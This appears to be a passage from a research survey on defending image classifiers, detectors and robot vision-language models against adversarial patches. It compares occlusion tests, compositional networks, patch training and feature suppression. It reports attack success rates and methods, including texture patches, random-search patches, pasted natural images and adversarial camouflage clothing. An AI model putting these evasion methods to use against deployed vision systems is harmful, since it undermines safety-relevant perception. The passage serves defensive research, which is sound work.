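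The scattered black squares themselves seem to have misled ResNet-50. Lost information can't explain its collapse, because the remaining squares were enough for DeiT. In Kassaw and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 still got 54 per cent right with a single black box over more than half of the object, though that test had far fewer classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a picture of a flatworm that a network labelled a crossword puzzle after random squares had been blacked out.

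*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains why convolutional networks have this problem. They slide filters over the whole picture, so every position needs some pixel value, and any value can act as evidence. A transformer works on a set of tokens, one for each square of the picture, so one can delete the tokens of the covered region before the network processes them, and the network receives no fill.

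Deleting a region's tokens would give the cleanest measure of how much occlusion alone affects a patch-trained transformer. An evaluator could record the model's answer after deletion, then fill the same region in turn with grey, a photograph of a dog and an optimized patch. If the model had learned to ignore only regions with the texture of optimized patches, its answer with the optimized patch would match its answer after deletion, but its answer with the dog often would not.

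A gain on occluded images would also need a control, because training without any attack can improve accuracy on them. *MixPro* (2023) describes a way of blending training images that made a small DeiT more accurate at every level of PatchDrop. *DropKey* (2022) reports a similar benefit from hiding random parts of the attention mechanism's input during training. A patch-trained model should therefore be compared with both an ordinary model and one trained on plain or random squares, such as Rao and colleagues' baseline.

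Small regions are best for testing whether an occluder's content does harm beyond hiding part of the object. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tested a model that estimates which way an object faces, using a black rectangle to cover a growing share of the box around each object. Accuracy fell only from 79.8 to 74.8 per cent as coverage rose from zero to 40 per cent, then dropped to 20.4 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. If classifiers behave similarly, hiding well under half the object lowers accuracy only a little, so any harm from the content is easy to see.

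The benchmark *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested 22 multimodal models that answer questions about pictures, and many did little better than chance at identifying an occlusion. Another benchmark, *CAPTURe* (2025), found that such models made larger errors in counting objects when something hid part of the scene. Occlusion invariance requires neither skill, because a model can give the same answer whatever fills a region without being able to report that anything is covered.

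### A network with a built-in occluder model

In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network designed for natural occlusion would also resist adversarial patches. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test because the comparison included a network trained with Rao and colleagues' method.

The design, called a compositional network or CompNet, describes each class by the parts expected at each position, such as a wheel at the lower left of a car. It also has an outlier model, learned from random natural images that contain none of the objects. At each position, the network uses either the class model or the outlier model, whichever explains the local features better.

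Suppose a patch covers one position, and the log-probability of its features is −9 under "car" and −3 under "bus". Without an outlier model, the patch favours "bus" by 6. If the outlier model gives −4, that score replaces the −9 for "car", "bus" keeps its −3, and the advantage shrinks to 1. If the patch resembles neither vehicle, both classes get −4 and the patch has no effect. The outlier model therefore removes the influence of content that fits no class and limits the influence of content that fits one.

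Cosgrove and colleagues used two attacks that don't need the network's gradients. One cuts patches from a stock of textures made to suggest particular classes, and the other sets the pixels by random search. Both also choose where the patches go. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on pictures of vehicles and other rigid objects when the patches covered 10 per cent of the picture.

| Network | One texture patch | Four texture patches | One random-search patch |
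|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary | 91.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG16, patch-trained | 34.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| CompNet | 7.8% | 24.9% | 18.0% |

Patch training clearly helped, but it produced nothing as effective as the outlier model. Splitting the same area into four patches more than doubled the attack's success on the patch-trained network, to nearly its level on the ordinary network. Rao and colleagues' training puts one patch in each picture, so the network may have learned to cope with a single compact patch rather than with covered regions in general. Four patches also give the attacker more choice of position, which could explain part of the rise.

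The CompNet resists patches but recognized only 61.7 per cent of clean traffic signs, compared with 95.5 per cent for the patch-trained network, because it confused speed limits that differ only in their digits. Combining it with an ordinary network raised clean accuracy to 93.0 per cent, but random-search patches then succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time, nearly as often as against the patch-trained network (79.4 per cent).

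Cosgrove and colleagues did not test the patch-trained network on natural occluders, although they already had the network and a suitable set of images. The comparison is therefore incomplete.

The built-in outlier model also works less well on harder pictures. In Kassaw and colleagues' tests, a compositional network was among the least accurate models with or without occlusion. When more than half of the object was hidden, zebra print lowered the network's accuracy by 21.5 points more than a black box did, compared with 11.7 for VGG-16. The stripes may have matched the parts the network had learned for zebras, in which case the outlier model would not have replaced those parts.

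### Benign robustness without adversarial robustness

A model can do well with every ordinary occluder and still fail against an optimized patch, because an attacker searches for the content that does the most harm, and a lamp post is only one example of what could fill the region. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, show how much a model's robustness to the two can differ. They trained a small DeiT and a ResNet-50 of similar size in exactly the same way, then took images that both classified correctly and altered some of the 196 squares in each.

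When 96 squares of each picture had natural corruptions, of the kind that bad weather or a poor camera might cause, DeiT misclassified 7.4 per cent of the pictures and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2 per cent. In a separate experiment, an adversarial patch replaced a single square, about 0.5 per cent of the picture, and DeiT misclassified 61.5 per cent while ResNet-50 misclassified 30.6 per cent. DeiT was therefore better than ResNet-50 at handling benign damage but much worse under attack.

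Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. DeiT gives corrupted squares little weight, but the weight depends on the square's contents, so an attacker can optimize a patch to attract attention. Corruptions don't cover a square as an object would, but by the same reasoning, a transformer that has learned to ignore a grey box could still attend to an optimized patch.

*IPG* reports a similar result for a detector. The researchers trained a second YOLOv5 to be robust to common occlusions, using altered pictures that included some with part of the content replaced by noise. Patches made by their method succeeded 59.3 per cent of the time against this detector and 60.0 per cent against the original.

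Good accuracy with benign occluders is therefore necessary for occlusion invariance but far from sufficient.

### Natural pictures that mislead

A natural picture chosen because it misleads the model falls between a random lamp post and an optimized patch. Casper and colleagues found such pictures by hand for their copy-and-paste attacks. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) automates the search, which gives an idea of how common such pictures are.

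The search proposed 50,000 natural pictures, which were pasted at random places into pictures of another class. Of these, 3,451 (6.9 per cent) made an ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label at least half the time. Among the 5,000 best candidates, about a fifth did. An average over random objects would hide this weakness, because most natural pictures do little harm.

Unrelated pairs of classes were harder to confuse, but 54 per cent of the natural patches worked on at least one picture, and the search found a working patch for 87 of 100 pairs. Unrelated pairs test a patch-trained model better than similar ones. For example, Casper and colleagues' attack that changes the label from Indian elephant to African elephant relies on features the two animals share, so the new label may be partly reasonable.

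An evaluator could easily paste the successful pictures into a patch-trained classifier's input, but would also have to repeat the search on that classifier.

### Real texture that looks like a patch

A model that discounts busy regions can also make the opposite error and ignore part of the object. Striped shirts, butterfly wings and pages of print have dense fine detail, and for some objects that detail is the best evidence of what they are.

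*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) points out that AdvCaT adversarial clothes look like ordinary camouflage. A detector that learned to discount such patterns would also discount most of a hiker in a camouflage jacket and trousers. Zheng and colleagues found the fine detail of naturalistic patches hard to distinguish from the background, so a texture rule strict enough to catch those patches would probably catch much ordinary scenery too.

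In *Detect and Suppress* (2026), Horiba and colleagues measured something close to the harm this error causes in robots. They studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features, and switched an adversarial patch on and off to find a feature that turned on and off with it. They then subtracted that feature's contribution from the network's activity.

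Constantly subtracting the feature that responds to the patch, with no patch present, lowered one model's success at its tasks from 54.4 to 35.2 per cent and the other's from 41.4 to 19.0. When the feature was subtracted only after a separate detector reported a patch, the first model kept its full success rate and the second fell to 36.6 per cent. The models evidently also use this feature on ordinary scenes. However, a patch-trained model that wrongly discounts one region could lose much less, because Horiba and colleagues subtracted the feature across the whole picture and neither of their models had patch training.

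Defences that don't look for texture can also make mistakes on ordinary scenes. In Cosgrove and colleagues' network, the outlier model sometimes takes over where a picture differs from the typical object, and signs on a car's door and window contributed to one of its errors. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) places a known object in the picture and reports an attack if the detector misses it. In one harmless photograph, a complex background hid the object and caused a false alarm.

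So far, there is little sign that patch-trained models wrongly discount patterned objects. Rao and colleagues' models lost almost no clean accuracy. In *IPG*, the share of objects the detector found in clean pictures rose slightly after training, from 59.6 to 60.8 per cent, whereas ignoring patterned objects should have lowered it. But these results are averages over all kinds of object, so they could mask a large loss on the few with busy surfaces. Comparing how well a model detects people in patterned and plain clothes, before and after patch training, would reveal such a loss without any new attack.
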